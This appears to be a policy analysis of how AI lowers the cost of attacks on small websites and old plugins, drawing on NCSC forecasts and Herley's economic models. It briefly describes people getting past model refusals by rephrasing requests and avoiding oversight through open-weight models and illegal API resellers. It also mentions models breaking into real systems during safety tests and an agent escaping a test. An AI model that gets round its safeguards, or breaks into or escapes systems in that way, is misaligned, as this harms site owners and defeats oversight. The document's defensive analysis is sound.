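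Earlier forecasts underestimated AI capability. In January 2024 the NCSC expected exploit development and spreading inside networks to keep depending on human expertise until 2025, and any limited gain to go to people who were already skilled. The spying case Anthropic reported in November 2025 and VULONE's records a year later showed agents doing most of the hands-on work.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, meaning a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on its probability scale. That judgement has held up better, since people still chose the targets in most known criminal cases. But nobody was directing the models that broke into real systems during safety tests.

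In the same assessment, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which had already fallen to days. VulnCheck's figures up to June 2026 show no clear sign of this in the first month after disclosure. The NCSC therefore seems to have underestimated what the models could do and, at least until that summer, overestimated what attackers would do with them.

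The most relevant forecast for small sites is probably one from June 2026. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. An old plugin on an old version of PHP is an example of such technology.

### When an exploit pays for itself

How many small sites attackers go after depends on profit as well as capability, because most website criminals want to make money. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Microsoft researcher Herley argues that a criminal's average gain per attack has to exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, in which doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks that need effort for each target.

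For a scalable attack on a plugin, the cost of making the exploit hardly depends on how many sites have the flaw. The exploit pays for itself if:

sites reached × chance of success × value per site > fixed cost of the exploit

Suppose an exploit costs $10,000 to make, works on 10% of the sites it reaches, and earns the attacker $1 per compromised site. The attacker then needs to reach 100,000 sites to break even. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $100, the break-even point also falls a hundredfold, to 1,000 sites. Attacking a plugin with 2,000 installations, which brings in $200, would then make a $100 profit instead of a $9,800 loss.

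The heavy attacks on Hunk Companion, a plugin with few installations, fit this rule because the exploit took almost no work to write. AI could make it just as easy to write exploits for many more plugins.

The number of extra sites at risk may still be limited. If attackers had previously targeted only the 300 most-installed plugins, which account for about 75% of active installations, adding every other plugin would give them at most a third more installations to attack. But flaws in less popular plugins may be easier to find and less likely to be fixed, so these plugins could account for a larger share of break-ins than of installations.

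The rule also leaves out the cost of sending requests. If requests cost two cents per site, the expected return per site drops from 10 cents to eight, and the attacker in the example needs 1,250 sites instead of 1,000. If they cost 10 cents or more per site, the attack never makes a profit, even with a free exploit.

Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, uses the cost per target to explain why most people escape harm despite neglecting basic security. Attacks that need individual effort are profitable only against unusually valuable victims, so most people never experience them.

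Cheap agents could weaken that protection. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking individually, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then has to find some visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

Such signs are rare. But if an agent made each attempt a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times more common among profitable targets than among other sites. A shop page or an address in a wealthy area might then be enough. Herley wrote before language models could do this work, so this extends the argument and is not a finding about attackers today.

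### Costs that AI does not remove

The opposite limit applies to the whole business. If making exploits is a tenth of a criminal's total cost, free exploits save at most a tenth. The rest may go on servers, on hiding from the police and on finding people who will pay for hacked sites. This table assumes that exploits become a hundred times cheaper and nothing else changes:

| Exploits' share of total cost | Total saving | Attacks the same budget pays for |
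|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 49.5% | 2.0 times as many |
| 90% | 89.1% | 9.2 times as many |

No published accounts show which row is closest for website crime. Herley thinks turning access into money is usually the hard part. Thieves who have stolen bank passwords, for example, need helpers to pass the money on before the bank reverses the transfer, and they run short of helpers long before passwords. The paper cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. That price is old and for personal computers, and a hacked website may be worth more.

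*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* suggests tracking such costs the way statisticians track inflation, by measuring how AI changes the price of each stage of an attack. An index like this could show whether exploits had become cheap while the other stages had not.

The two calculations are compatible. A gang that already has servers and customers can target one more plugin for little more than the price of the exploit, so cheaper exploits can lead it to target many more plugins. Its total income may hardly grow, because spammers and scammers will pay for only so many sites. Attackers could therefore compromise far more sites while earning less from each.

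That would still be bad for the owners, whose losses have little to do with the attacker's profit. A professional clean-up can cost $3,000, which is more than 10,000 times what an infected computer fetched in Herley's example. The economic model in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* assumes for simplicity that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. This is badly wrong for small sites, and would lead to underestimating the damage from attacks that earn very little.

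None of this applies to attackers who don't want money. An activist may deface a site for attention, and an agent that has escaped from a test doesn't need to recover the cost of an attack.

### Whether a wave of attacks is coming

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026). Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. RAND's retest is the best evidence for this view, because it used agents that anyone could buy.

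On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is the strongest official sign of a change so far. It could mean that there are more attacks or that existing attackers have switched to new tools, and only a count of all attacks could distinguish the two. Martin also notes that, although capable agents had been on sale for months by then, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found.

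Others think AI mostly speeds up what criminals were already doing. VulnCheck calls the effect on exploitation "real but modest". The NCSC staff who reported the November rise also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal lacked. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attackers will gain speed, scale and efficiency but keep much the same goals. According to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking people.

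This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an AI agent would also try known flaws and stolen passwords first. The methods used in an attack therefore don't show whether AI made it cheaper. If Herley is right, lower costs alone can lead attackers to target victims nobody would have bothered with before.

Some researchers expect defenders to gain more in the end but poorly protected organisations to suffer first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts that AI will eventually strengthen defence, but more slowly than it strengthens attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to "trailing-edge" organisations, those furthest behind on security. It argues that a shortage of human labour has limited the number of attacks, and that AI threatens to remove that limit. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the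 best tools for everything they own, while an attacker can still afford to attack one part of it.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes a related point about speed: defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses nothing if their agent breaks a website, but a hosting company that lets an agent rewrite its customers' sites is responsible for every shop that stops taking payments.

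The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, though it says they will have to invest to benefit. On a small site, most of that advantage belongs to the host and the people who maintain the software, since the owner may not know which version of PHP the site runs. WordPress's forced update in July shows that maintainers can protect sites whose owners do nothing. In Patchstack's test, however, hosts stopped only about a quarter of attacks on known plugin flaws. The prediction that small sites will lose out in the transition is therefore more convincing for plugins than for WordPress core or PHP.

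### Whether restricting models helps

AI companies try to keep dangerous abilities from criminals by training models to refuse harmful requests, closing the accounts of users who misuse them and offering some of their strongest models only to approved defenders. In RAND's trial, refusals slowed participants down, but many got an answer after rephrasing the request. Aguirre and colleagues still recommend that companies focus on not enabling new attackers, which makes sense if AI helps beginners most at the start.

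Restricted access has had at least one clear benefit for websites. Calif found its PHP2Shell attack through OpenAI's programme for defenders, well before the first recorded attempt to use it. But Kues found wp2shell with an ordinary subscription, so a generally available model can also find a critical flaw.

Attackers can also avoid AI suppliers' oversight. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no supplier can monitor its use or switch it off. The resellers sell access to commercial models without the supplier's permission, which makes it harder to trace the real user.

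The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months and AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for task length still holds, the longest tasks a criminal can complete with an open model are about 40% as long as those the best closed models can handle. This difference matters for hard problems, such as making a PHP2Shell exploit that works on every server, but much less for exploiting a missing permission check in an old plugin, which commercially available models can already do.

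Another weakness of restrictions is that exploits used in mass attacks can be copied. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to get a model to write an exploit and safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten still succeed, and if one of them sells or publishes the exploit, the other 990 can copy it, as attackers could with wp2shell. Safeguards work better against attacks that need an agent for every target, because each criminal has to keep getting past them.

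Restrictions therefore mainly give defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. Six months is long enough for a well-funded project to search its own code for vulnerabilities and for a large host to move customers off an old version of PHP. But a site with an abandoned booking plugin benefits only if somebody removes the plugin in that time.
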